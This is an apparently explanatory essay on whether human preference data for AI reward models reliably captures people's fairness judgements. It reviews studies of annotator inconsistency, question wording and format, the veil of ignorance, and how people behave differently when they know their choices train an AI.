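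The formula assumes that nobody changes their mind. But 15 of the 100 people would also switch if nobody clicked by mistake and those 15 talked to a colleague on Wednesday and came to think that effort should count for more. If 70 people had firm views and the other 30 had no view and guessed both times, half of those 30 would happen to guess differently the second time, so 15 people would again switch.

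A third round of questions would help to distinguish these possibilities, and many more rounds would help further:

| What is happening among the 100 people | Switch between Monday and Friday | Of those 15, how many return to their first answer in the third round | Pattern over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a settled view but make mistakes 8% of the time | 15 | About half | Everyone gives her usual answer about 92% of the time |
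| 30 have no view and guess | 15 | About half | 30 people split evenly between the answers; 70 never vary |
| 15 change their minds for good | 15 | None | 15 people give one answer, then only the other |

In the first row, only about half return because Monday's click is as likely to have been the mistake as Friday's. Three rounds can therefore help separate a lasting change of mind from mistakes or guessing, but separating mistakes from guessing takes more rounds. Most annotators, like Maria, answer a question once, and a single round can't distinguish between any of these three explanations.

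Keswani and colleagues also tried to learn how people decided. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 choices. The model estimates how much weight the person gave to each of the eight facts and predicts which patient she would choose in a new case. They then had each person's models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 randomly generated choices and measured how often the predictions agreed, correcting for chance. If two models agree on 80% of choices and chance alone would give 50%, the score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. They call a low score model instability.

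Either kind of instability can occur without the other. Maria may waver over a team where effort and need nearly balance, even though the weight she gives each never changes. That would be response instability without model instability. Or she may gradually stop caring about need and still give the same answer to an easy question, because every other consideration supports that answer.

The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure. Of these, 147 people were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, 55 had unstable responses but stable models, and 49 had stable responses but unstable models. Because the split is at the median, "unstable" means only less stable than the typical participant.

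The two groups with stable responses came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. The 55 people with unstable responses but stable models considered many facts throughout and changed their approach little. The 153 people whose responses and models were both unstable also considered many facts, but the weight they gave each fact changed a lot between sessions.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on their later answers. The model's errors should grow over time if the person's judgement is changing, but not if their answers vary only through random mistakes. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased over time when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session. The increase for the second session was not statistically significant.

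That is some evidence of real change, but people also get tired or bored over five sessions, which would make their answers drift too. An unstable model doesn't prove that someone has changed her mind either, because a model fitted to 60 choices, some of them mistakes, will come out somewhat differently each time even if her priorities stay the same. Agreement between models fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. The researchers acknowledge that choices alone can't show why a particular person changed, so the study only partly separates real changes of mind from noise.

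People may give stable answers for reasons other than the ones they report. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings were furthest from the fitted weights among the people with the most stable responses. They tended to base their decisions on a few facts but name more as important, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant.

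### Weak preferences, mistakes and second thoughts

Economists and statisticians have a standard model for a person who wavers, called a random-utility model. Each option has a fixed value to the person plus a random part that varies between occasions, so she will sometimes choose the option she usually likes less. The formula for reward models has this form, so if Maria chose equal shares on 75% of occasions, her choices would count as a weak preference for answer A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable.

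This works well if Maria wavers because both answers have merit, but the model doesn't show whether that is the reason. The other 25% of her clicks might depend on which answer was on the left, which a developer wouldn't want a chatbot to learn. A person who splits evenly between the answers may be torn between two principles she holds strongly, or she may have no opinion. The model would record her as indifferent in either case.

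If a developer collects enough answers, random mistakes are unlikely to change which option gets the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators favour equal shares and everyone clicks the wrong option 8% of the time. About 58% of the clicks will then favour equal shares, so the majority is smaller but still right. But mistakes and guesses may lean one way. If people with no opinion tend to click on equal shares because it looks like the safe answer, adding annotators won't correct the result. The PluriHarms annotators with less consistent ratings were also more lenient, so it would be unwise to assume that inconsistent answers don't lean one way.

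Developers can't easily solve this by hiring more consistent annotators either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income and political views barely predicted how consistent an annotator would be, and that inconsistency remained among annotators who passed attention checks.

More reassuringly, the larger kidney study suggests that people hold some moral judgements firmly when the case is clear. Most people would probably say, today and next month, that a manager who promised to share a bonus should not keep all of it. Preference data on such cases are likely to be reliable, but developers need them least, since almost any source would give the same answer. People also disagreed more with one another on the kidney choices where their own answers were less stable. Maria's question, where equality and effort conflict, probably belongs with the contested cases.

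People can also have good reasons to change their answers. Maria may realise on Friday that the person who did half the work also trained the other three, and a developer should want to record that change. But later answers are not always better. The kidney participants who came to rely on one fact may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been saving effort after hundreds of choices. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to follow the change only in the first case.

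A developer can start cheaply by repeating some questions, which would identify people who often contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each annotator, with 20 or more other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. To find out whether Maria had guessed, made a mistake or changed her mind, the developer would also have to show her both of her answers and ask which one she stands by, and why.

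## How the form of the question changes the answer

People who answer a question the same way every month may still answer differently when a developer rewords it or offers other options. Suppose Maria has a settled view of how to split the $10,000 bonus. She thinks the person who did half the work should get somewhat more, say $3,400, and the other three $2,200 each. To learn her view, a developer has to decide which answers to offer her, whether to have her compare or rate them, what to tell her about the team, and whether to make her a member of it. Each decision can change what she seems to think.

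### Options the question leaves out

Maria thinks the hardest worker should get $3,400, but the two answers on her screen give that worker $2,500 (Answer A) and $5,000 (Answer B). She picks A because it is closer, and her choice is recorded as a vote for equal shares. If a third answer had given the hardest worker a modest premium, she would have chosen it.

The best-known dispute about missing options concerns self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions through a website that drew visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session had 13 dilemmas. The researchers varied nine factors, including how many people were in danger, their age, gender, fitness and social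 status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

Awad and colleagues estimated the influence of each factor with conjoint analysis, which averages over everything else that differs between the two groups. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than the probability of sparing old ones, or roughly 75% against 25%. Visitors also tended to spare women over men and high-status people over low-status people, though less strongly. Awad and colleagues point out that the result for age conflicts with the guidelines of a German ethics commission, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features.

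Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the website didn't let people choose equal treatment. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey. One version asked, for instance, whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other added the option of treating the lives of men and women equally. When there were only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was also offered, 97.9% chose it.

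These two figures don't contradict each other. Someone who wants a car to ignore gender may still slightly prefer to save women if she has to choose, and the two-option version counts that slight preference the same as a strong one. A forced choice can therefore reveal a real tie-breaker. But a manufacturer that programmed its cars to favour women would be applying the tie-breaker in place of the rule that almost everyone preferred. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a version with black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't show that people want cars to take race into account.

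In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine team concedes that visitors could not say outright that age should not count. But visitors could have ignored age when choosing, and if millions had, the effect of age would have been near zero.

The team also objects that the rival survey's first two options contain the word "kill" and the third does not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy as the third. Bigman and Gray had also run a second survey, whose third option said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first survey. Some of that drop may come from a change in participants, since the second survey used American workers on Mechanical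 Turk and the first used samples chosen to resemble the two countries' populations. Large majorities in the second survey still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

The team also had unpublished data of its own, from nine sliders that visitors could set after the 13 dilemmas. One slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the midpoint meant valuing both equally. Of the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more chose the midpoint than any other position for gender and fitness. For age and lawfulness, the answers clearly favoured the young and the law-abiding. The sliders conflicted with the earlier choices only on status. Visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality. The team suspects that the earlier choices reflected an implicit bias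 that these people would not want a car to act on.

The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's own choices, which may have kept some people close to those positions, but the pattern was similar among those who had moved the relevant slider. The two studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Given the chance, people in both mostly declined to discriminate by gender or status. On age, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while the Moral Machine's visitors favoured the young, and neither result can be treated as the public's view independently of the question that produced it. Forced choices alone would not have shown which preferences people would keep when offered a third option.

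### Comparing and rating

Some developers ask annotators which of two answers is better, and others ask them to score each answer separately. Maria might give different verdicts in the two formats. If she sees answer B alone, she may give it 5 out of 7 because it fits her principle that pay should follow work. If she sees answer A alone, she may give it 4 because it ignores who did the work. If she sees both together, the amounts stand out, and she may choose A because B leaves the other three with $1,667 each, a third of what their colleague gets.

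Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested how often the two formats disagree. They took 500 pairs of chatbot answers to everyday requests and recruited 26 annotators on Mechanical Turk. Thirteen of them scored single answers from 1 to 7. The other 13 compared the answers in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and checked whether both groups had reached the same result:

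| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Scores: first answer higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Scores: second answer higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The groups agreed on 40.6% of the pairs and disagreed on about 60%, the figure in Bansal and colleagues' abstract. Most of the disagreements were between a tie in one format and a winner in the other, which happened in 45% of all pairs. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. Ties were common in the scores partly because about 80% of the answers got more than 4 out of 7, which left little room to separate them.

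The researchers think that annotators attend to different qualities in each format. In one example, the people comparing two answers preferred the second for its density and found the first dull. The people scoring the answers marked the second down for being dense and straying from the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes density as tending to raise scores, so the direction of the shift is unclear even if the shift is real.

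Judgements may also differ between formats simply because people disagree with one another and with themselves even when the format stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had participants compare the same two answers in the same format in two sessions. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

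Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between people using the same format. They checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, gave half a point if only one side had called the pair equal, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives about 63% (40.6 plus half of 45), so people who used different formats disagreed about as much as people who used the same one. This comparison is imprecise, because the combined verdict of three people should be steadier than that of one, and that difference could hide a modest effect of format. But most of the 60% disagreement probably comes from close calls and differences between people.

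The closest later study used the same people for both formats, which removes one of these problems. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. Each expert scored paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. (The paper describes Bansal's annotators as the same people in both formats, but they were separate groups.) The experts agreed more closely when their rankings came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements in each format.

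This doesn't replicate the 60% figure, since it measures agreement between experts rather than between formats, and judging brushwork is very different from judging bonuses. Closer agreement also doesn't prove that comparisons are more accurate. Zhao and colleagues argue that each format supplies something the other lacks. Comparisons put the paintings in order, and scores show how good they are on a common scale. Scores can matter a great deal on a question of fairness. If a manager proposed to keep either the whole bonus or nine tenths of it, annotators would choose the second plan nearly every time, and only a score would show that they thought both were outrageous.

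The choice of format can also affect which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using judgements from an AI model because they had too few from people. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot, and had people judge the chosen answers against a reference model's. When people compared answers, the chatbot's success rate rose from 34% without a reward model to 39% with the one trained on scores and 45% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored the answers instead, each reward model raised the success rate by 4 to 5 points. The reward model trained on comparisons therefore had a clear advantage only when people also judged the answers by comparing them.

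Bansal and colleagues discarded every pair marked "equal" before training on comparisons, because the usual formula can't learn from them. If an annotator judged two ways of dividing a bonus equally fair, that judgement would have no influence on a reward model trained this way, although a developer might want a chatbot to know that both are acceptable.

### What the respondent knows

Suppose the manager adds that, while one person did half the work on the project, the other three were looking after that person's regular customers. Maria may now choose equal shares even if a modest premium is on the list. She still believes that pay should match work, but she has learned that the work was more evenly spread than she thought.

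Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of background affects judgements of an AI system in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. They focused on infra-marginality, a problem with judging fairness by group averages. A system that applies the same rule to everyone can produce different results for two groups because the groups already differ.

Tong and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants in which police rearrested 21% of the Black defendants and 12% of the White ones. A system that predicted no rearrests would be correct for 79% of the Black defendants and 88% of the White ones, even though it made the same prediction for everyone. Someone who defines fairness as equal accuracy would have to call it unfair. That person might be wrong about the system but still right to be suspicious, because the difference in arrests may reflect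 unequal policing, and the averages don't show whether it does.

The study used an invented hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, participants learned that a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, that a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and that the hospital had three times as much data on Race A. They then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

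- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

Each participant answered 28 such questions, which combined seven versions of the accuracy figures with four versions of the amount of data. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no figures for them, equal accuracy at the higher level got better ratings than unequal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. Its lead was statistically significant over equal accuracy at the midpoint but less certain over equal accuracy at the higher level, where p-values were below 0.1 in three of four cases.

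The result is odd, because 88% for both races would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people may have anchored on the separate models' figures and treated them as normal. The system that kept the gap had exactly those figures, so it may have looked like the expected answer. Participants may also have doubted that a hospital could reach 88% for Race B, in which case they were rating how believable the system was.

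The way ratings varied with the amount of data gives some reason to think participants were also reasoning about causes. When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When it had more data but lower accuracy, participants rated the system that kept the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. That makes sense if they thought a gap was more acceptable when a shortage of data couldn't explain it. Anchoring alone would predict the same preference in both cases. Still, the researchers report no direct test of whether the two patterns differ, and one result can reach significance while a similar one just misses it.

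Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded a further 109, partly for answering repeated questions inconsistently or going too fast. They had recruited through mailing lists for computer scientists and graduate students and through data science groups on LinkedIn, so the remaining 85 are a poor guide to what the public thinks. But an advantage of the filtering is that those who remained gave similar ratings when a question came up twice and different ratings when the background changed, as one would expect if they held stable judgements that depended on the facts.

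If Maria chose equal shares because of the customers, a chatbot trained on her click may recommend equal shares to another manager whose question doesn't mention customers, even where she would not. Developers can reduce this risk by stating in the question the facts that annotators rely on, so that the model receives them too.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Now suppose Maria is on the team rather than an outsider. She would get $2,500 more under answer B if she did half the work, and $833 more under answer A if she were one of the other three. Either way, her own interest may influence what she calls fair.

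The philosopher John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance to remove this influence. He asked what principles people would agree on for their society if they did not know their own place in it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes the people behind the veil as unaware of their social status, race, gender, assets, abilities and education, among other things. Without this knowledge, they can't design the rules to suit themselves. Rawls expected them to protect whoever ended up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever produced the most benefit overall.

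Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five experiments with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the experiments participants believed they were people. Each player was randomly assigned a field with many trees or few. The participant then chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest, either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest chose before finding out.

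People who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off. In the second experiment, which had 890 participants, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times those of people who knew their field. If half of the people who knew their field chose it, that ratio would mean that about 72% of those who didn't know chose it. The ratio was 9.3 in the first, smaller experiment (margin of error 2.7 to 37.6) and 2.2 in a version where participants moved a figure around the fields in real time.

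One alternative explanation is caution. In the bonus case, equal shares give Maria $2,500 for certain. Answer B gives her a one in four chance of $5,000 and a three in four chance of $1,667, which also averages $2,500. If she doesn't know her place and dislikes risk, she will choose equal shares even if she gives no thought to fairness. Weidinger and colleagues measured participants' attitudes to risk and asked them to explain their choice. In the first experiment, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether the explanation mentioned fairness or equality accounted for 51%.

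That favours fairness, but less decisively than it seems to, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and "it seemed fairer" is a natural way to justify a cautious choice. In the fourth experiment, participants knew that the others were programs, which gain nothing from fair treatment. People behind the veil were still more likely to choose help for the worst-off, which Weidinger and colleagues call surprising. Caution would explain this, since the participant might be the one with the poor field, but here too mentions of fairness predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did.

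The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose now. The most informative cases were people who had benefited from their principle but would lose by it in the new position. In the second experiment, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest, the veil made no such difference, with 29% keeping the principle if they had chosen it behind the veil and 33% if they had known their field.

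Part of the gap between 66% and 30% follows from the design. People who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst-off, and a better field removed that reason. Their switching shows that many of the original choices followed self-interest. People behind the veil hadn't necessarily found a deeper conviction, particularly as the second choice was hypothetical and they lost nothing by sticking to a principle.

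Critics of the veil also say it takes people too far from real life. *Oklahoma State University's Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, accepts some of this criticism but answers that people's own concerns bias their thinking about justice, and that considering other points of view helps. In the bonus case, the veil would stop Maria from favouring herself. But the players in the experiment got their fields by luck, while her colleague worked for a larger share. If she imagines that the four places on the team are assigned by lottery, she may forget that one of them involves twice the effort, and choose equal shares for a reason she would reject once she remembered that effort.

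### Telling a distortion from a different judgement

Maria has chosen equal shares from a list of two options, a modest premium from a list of three, and equal shares again after learning about the customers. She has also scored answer B above answer A and then chosen A over B. She may want B if she is the hardest worker and A if she doesn't know which worker she will be. A developer who dismisses all of these differences as inconsistency would lose information about what she thinks.

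A useful test of a change to the question is whether she would say, once she understood it, that it ought to have made a difference. She would say no about a missing option, or about the word "kill" appearing in two options out of three. If these change her answer, they distort the record of her judgement. She would say yes about the customers, because they bear on who deserves what. Her place on the team is less clear. "What would I accept as the hardest worker?" and "What would I choose for a team if I could be anyone in it?" are separate questions, and she can answer both sincerely, but it would be a mistake to record one answer as if it were the other. The change between scoring and comparing may pass or fail this test, depending on whether she changes her mind because she has noticed what three colleagues would lose or because one answer looks longer beside the other.

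Researchers need to rule out noise before they apply this test. They could give half of the annotators the same question twice in the same form, and the other half the question in two forms. If 32% of the first half and 35% of the second changed their answer, the form would matter little, but it would matter a lot if 60% of the second half did. A researcher who saw only the 35% might blame the form for changes that would have happened anyway.

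The next step is to vary the suspect feature on its own. Weidinger and colleagues came close to this in their fifth experiment, replacing the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" but keeping the bar charts of the results. The veil no longer had a significant effect on choices. Perhaps people had taken the phrase "most disadvantaged" as a cue to the decent answer, which would be a distortion. Or perhaps people need words to see what is at stake in a bar chart, and the neutral labels left out something relevant. With only 235 participants, the experiment may also have missed a smaller effect. People behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the others did, which fits poorly with the idea that the original descriptions had prompted them to think about it. A description such as "help the players whose fields have the fewest trees" could separate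 the explanations, since it conveys the same facts without the moral overtone.

Asking people which of their two answers they stand by also helps here, provided that researchers explain what changed between the questions. Maria might withdraw her vote for equal shares on seeing the third option, but defend her change of mind about the customers. The form of this follow-up question can also affect the answer, because people like to appear consistent and some will defend whatever they said first. A comparison group helps with this problem. The participants who had known their field felt the same pull towards consistency as those behind the veil, and 70% of them still abandoned help for the worst-off when it no longer suited them.

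## How people change when they know they are training AI

Maria is deciding how to split a bonus, and she knows that a company will train a chatbot on her choices. If a friend described the same case over lunch, she might say that the person who did half the work deserved $5,000. For the chatbot, she may think of all the managers who will ask it the same question, and choose equal shares because they seem safer to teach. Asking her again wouldn't reveal the difference, since she would still know the purpose. To detect it, researchers have to give two groups the same task and tell only one of them that an AI system will learn from it.

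### Turning down money to teach a machine

Treiman and colleagues studied this with the ultimatum game. In their first experiment, 213 people each played 24 rounds as the responder, accepting or rejecting a share of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from people who had taken part in a separate experiment. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed anything below $4 as unfair.

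The researchers told 110 randomly chosen players that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. In every round, these players also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 players were also invited to a follow-up session but heard nothing about training.

The players who were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the other players did (p = 0.01), but the two groups accepted fair offers at similar rates (p = 0.58). The paper shows acceptance rates only in charts, but the test statistics and group sizes imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers, which is conventionally between a small and a medium effect.

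Rejecting an offer cost players less than its stated dollar amount. Players received a fixed fee plus 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so an offer of $3 was worth 15 cents if that round was chosen. If each amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up about 5 cents on average.

Players were promised a 15% bonus in the follow-up session. If being strict now led the AI to offer $5 later instead of $2, a player would earn 45 cents more from that round. The players may therefore have been strict to increase their own later earnings.

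Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 335 people in three groups. One group heard nothing about training, another expected to meet the AI it trained, and the third knew that only other people would meet it. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the group that heard nothing, by about 0.62 and 0.69 standard deviations, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Since the third group could gain nothing from the AI's later offers, self-interest is unlikely to be the main reason for the extra rejections. The effect was larger than in the first experiment, although the procedure was almost the same, so its true size is uncertain.

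In this second experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers classed as fair, apparently because they rejected $4 more often. The first experiment showed no such difference. If the difference is real, it matters more than a change in responses to $1 offers, because offers around $4 are common in ordinary play.

Stricter answers could change what an AI system offers. Suppose the AI is splitting $10, learns which offers people accept, and then makes the offer that earns it the most on average. If 60% of people accept $3, 90% accept $4 and 98% accept $5, these offers earn the AI an average of $4.20, $5.40 and $4.90, so it will offer $4. Now suppose that people who know they are training it accept $3 only 40% of the time and $4 only 75% of the time. Offering $4 now earns the AI $4.50, less than the $4.90 it earns by offering $5, so it will offer $5 even to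 people who would have taken $4. They get a better deal, but the AI has a wrong estimate of what they accept in ordinary play.

The researchers never told the real players how the AI would use their choices, so the players didn't know it would learn this way. An AI that simply copied responders would learn to reject low offers but might learn nothing about making fair ones.

### Teaching, being watched and habit

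Treiman and colleagues think that people rejected low offers because they wanted the AI to be fair. This explanation fits the second experiment, but they mention others. Players who trained an AI for strangers may have assumed that strangers were training one for them, and wanted to return the favour. The stakes were also tiny, and earlier studies found that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved.

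Another possible explanation is the webcam picture, which may have made players feel watched. People who feel watched may act more fairly even when they aren't thinking about teaching the AI. Only the training groups saw the picture, so the experiments changed both what players knew and what they saw. A better experiment would show the picture to everyone and tell only half of the players about the training. The constant reminder may also have led players to guess that the researchers hoped to see principled choices.

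Being watched might not make people reject more offers, though. Turning down $2 can look principled, but it can also look spiteful because it leaves the other player with nothing. The two explanations also raise much the same concern for a developer, because annotators know both that their answers train an AI and that someone may check their work.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the same kind of shift in five studies. According to the WashU news report *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and players stayed stricter after learning that their decisions no longer trained an AI. Kool called this an example of habit formation.

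If players had rejected low offers only to teach the AI, they should have stopped once it was no longer learning. Some may have carried on out of habit or to stay consistent with their earlier choices, and others may have decided, after thinking about what an AI ought to learn, that $3 was unfair. Having players divide money in a dictator game could help separate these explanations, because a stricter idea of fairness might lead them to give more, whereas a habit of pressing "reject" would not.

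If training AI changed people's behaviour lastingly, it would be harder to check whether their judgements match everyday fairness. Suppose Maria spends six months choosing equal splits while training a chatbot, and then divides her own team's bonus equally. A researcher would find that her answers matched her conduct, but the annotation work might have changed her conduct. To tell, the researcher would need to know how she divided money before she took the job.

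*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments on whether people make these changes intuitively, following social norms, or deliberately, to increase their own gain. The original game can't easily separate the two, because rejecting a low offer is both what a fairness norm suggests and a sensible way to get better offers later. They can be distinguished if accepting low offers now leads to higher earnings later, because a player who is calculating should then accept the low offers, while one who is following a norm should still reject them.

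If annotators are calculating, a developer might be able to change their answers by changing their incentives, but this would probably do little if they respond without thinking. The experiments leave the players' motives open, and WashU reports that Kool is also cautious about them.

People who can shape an AI don't always teach it fairness. Treiman and colleagues describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The ultimatum players and Tay's users had different aims, but neither group's behaviour was a good guide to how they would have acted if no AI had been learning from them.

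### Dividing money while an algorithm learns

Responders can only accept or refuse what someone else proposes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) studied people who trained an algorithm by dividing money themselves. They recruited students at Goethe University Frankfurt and paired each of 161 dictators, who divided the money, with a receiver. Both members of a pair first completed the same tedious search tasks for the same number of points, so neither had earned a larger share.

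Each dictator then made 30 choices between two divisions. For example, one option might give the dictator 800 points and the receiver 400, while the other gave each 600. A hundred points were worth one euro. An algorithm used the 30 choices to predict what the dictator would choose in a 31st case, and made that choice for them. The researchers paid out the 31st choice and one of the first 30, drawn at random, so the algorithm's decision counted for as much in the payout as the dictator's 30 choices combined.

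All the dictators knew they were training the algorithm. The groups differed in whom its decisions would affect and how. In the table, a selfish choice is one that gave the dictator at least as much as the other option. The last column includes only cases where one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver.

| What the algorithm's learning would affect | Selfish choices, all cases | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
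|---|---|---|
| The dictator's own pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Also a later pair of strangers | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Also a later pair, with the dictator receiving half of what the later dictator got | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of receiving half of the later receiver's payoff instead | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| The dictator's own pair, with a 50% chance that the two payoffs in the 31st case would be swapped | 63.9% | 58.2% |

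The first three groups did not differ significantly, so dictators were not significantly more generous when they knew that the algorithm would also decide for strangers. They were much less selfish when their extra payment depended on the later pair and they didn't know whose payoff they would share (58.7% against 73.0%, p < 0.001). Veil-of-ignorance experiments also found that people chose more fairly when they didn't know which position they would occupy.

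Some of that change is self-interest, because a dictator who may receive the receiver's payoff has a reason to raise it. Comparing the last two rows helps show how much. Suppose the algorithm repeats the dictator's choice. If the swap affects only his own pair, a purely selfish dictator should give up a point whenever the receiver gains more than three points. If the swap affects only the extra payment from the later pair, that threshold rises to nine, because less of his money depends on the swap.

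A selfish dictator would therefore pick the selfish option in 80% of cases when the swap concerned the later pair, and in 70% when it concerned his own. The real dictators instead picked it less often when the later pair was involved (58.7%) than when it was not (63.9%). This is the best evidence in the study that people cared about how their training would affect others, but the difference was small and uncertain. The p-value was 0.081 for all cases and 0.039 for those with conflicting interests, and most of the evidence disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The larger gap, between 73.0% and 58.7%, remained significant after the correction.

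Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much the dictators valued the receivers' money, using this formula:

U = (1 − w) × dictator's payoff + w × receiver's payoff

A dictator with a w of 0 cares only about his own money, and one with a w of 0.5 values a point for the receiver as much as a point for himself. A negative w means he would pay to reduce the receiver's payoff. When dictators knew whose payoff in the later pair they would share, w was 0.34 if they were ahead of the receiver and −0.04 if they were behind. When they didn't know, w was 0.51 if they were ahead and 0.25 if they were behind. The change in financial incentives would raise a selfish person's w only from 0 to 0.1, so it can't account for all the increase.

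As with the veil, caution could account for some of the rest, because cautious people prefer similar payoffs. But w increased more among dictators who were behind, and when they gave the receiver more, the gap between the payoffs grew. A merely cautious person wouldn't pay to widen the gap, so concern for the combined payoff is a better explanation there. When the selfish option reduced that combined payoff, dictators whose extra payment could switch chose it only 27% of the time, compared with 38% for those who faced a swap in their own pair.

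The dictators who didn't know whose later payoff they would share also took longer, 13.9 seconds per choice compared with 9.9 for those who did. They may have been thinking harder about the receiver or needed more time to understand a more complicated payment rule.

### Sharing the training with other people

Most AI systems learn from many people. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the same 30 choices to test what happens when a dictator supplies only part of the training data. A person is pivotal if their own choices determine the outcome.

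| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Selfish choices, all cases | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator's alone, but it decided only for another pair | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| The dictator's and one other person's | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator's and 99 other people's | 79.2% | 80.3% |

Dictators who trained the AI with others were more selfish than those who trained it alone, and sharing the training with one other person had about as much effect as sharing it with 99. When interests conflicted, the proportion of selfish choices rose from about two thirds to four fifths.

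This might have been a response to incentives. A dictator who supplies 1% of the data has almost no influence over what the algorithm will pay him in the 31st case, so he may take more in the earlier cases to make up for it. The second row tests this, because those dictators had no influence over their own payment from the algorithm but alone determined its decision for another pair. They were no more selfish than dictators who trained an algorithm for themselves. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing the training made people feel less responsible, which gave them an excuse to keep more.

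Each group contained only about 30 dictators, and the 34 in the first row were also the comparison group for the companion study on later pairs. If those 34 happened to be unusually generous, both studies would be misleading. That seems unlikely, because results were similar (71 to 73%) in other groups whose position was certain and who trained an algorithm alone, for their own or another pair. Sharing probably did make a difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence, Distributional Fairness, and Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), also concludes that diffused responsibility weakened people's concern for others and produced algorithms that favoured selfish decisions.

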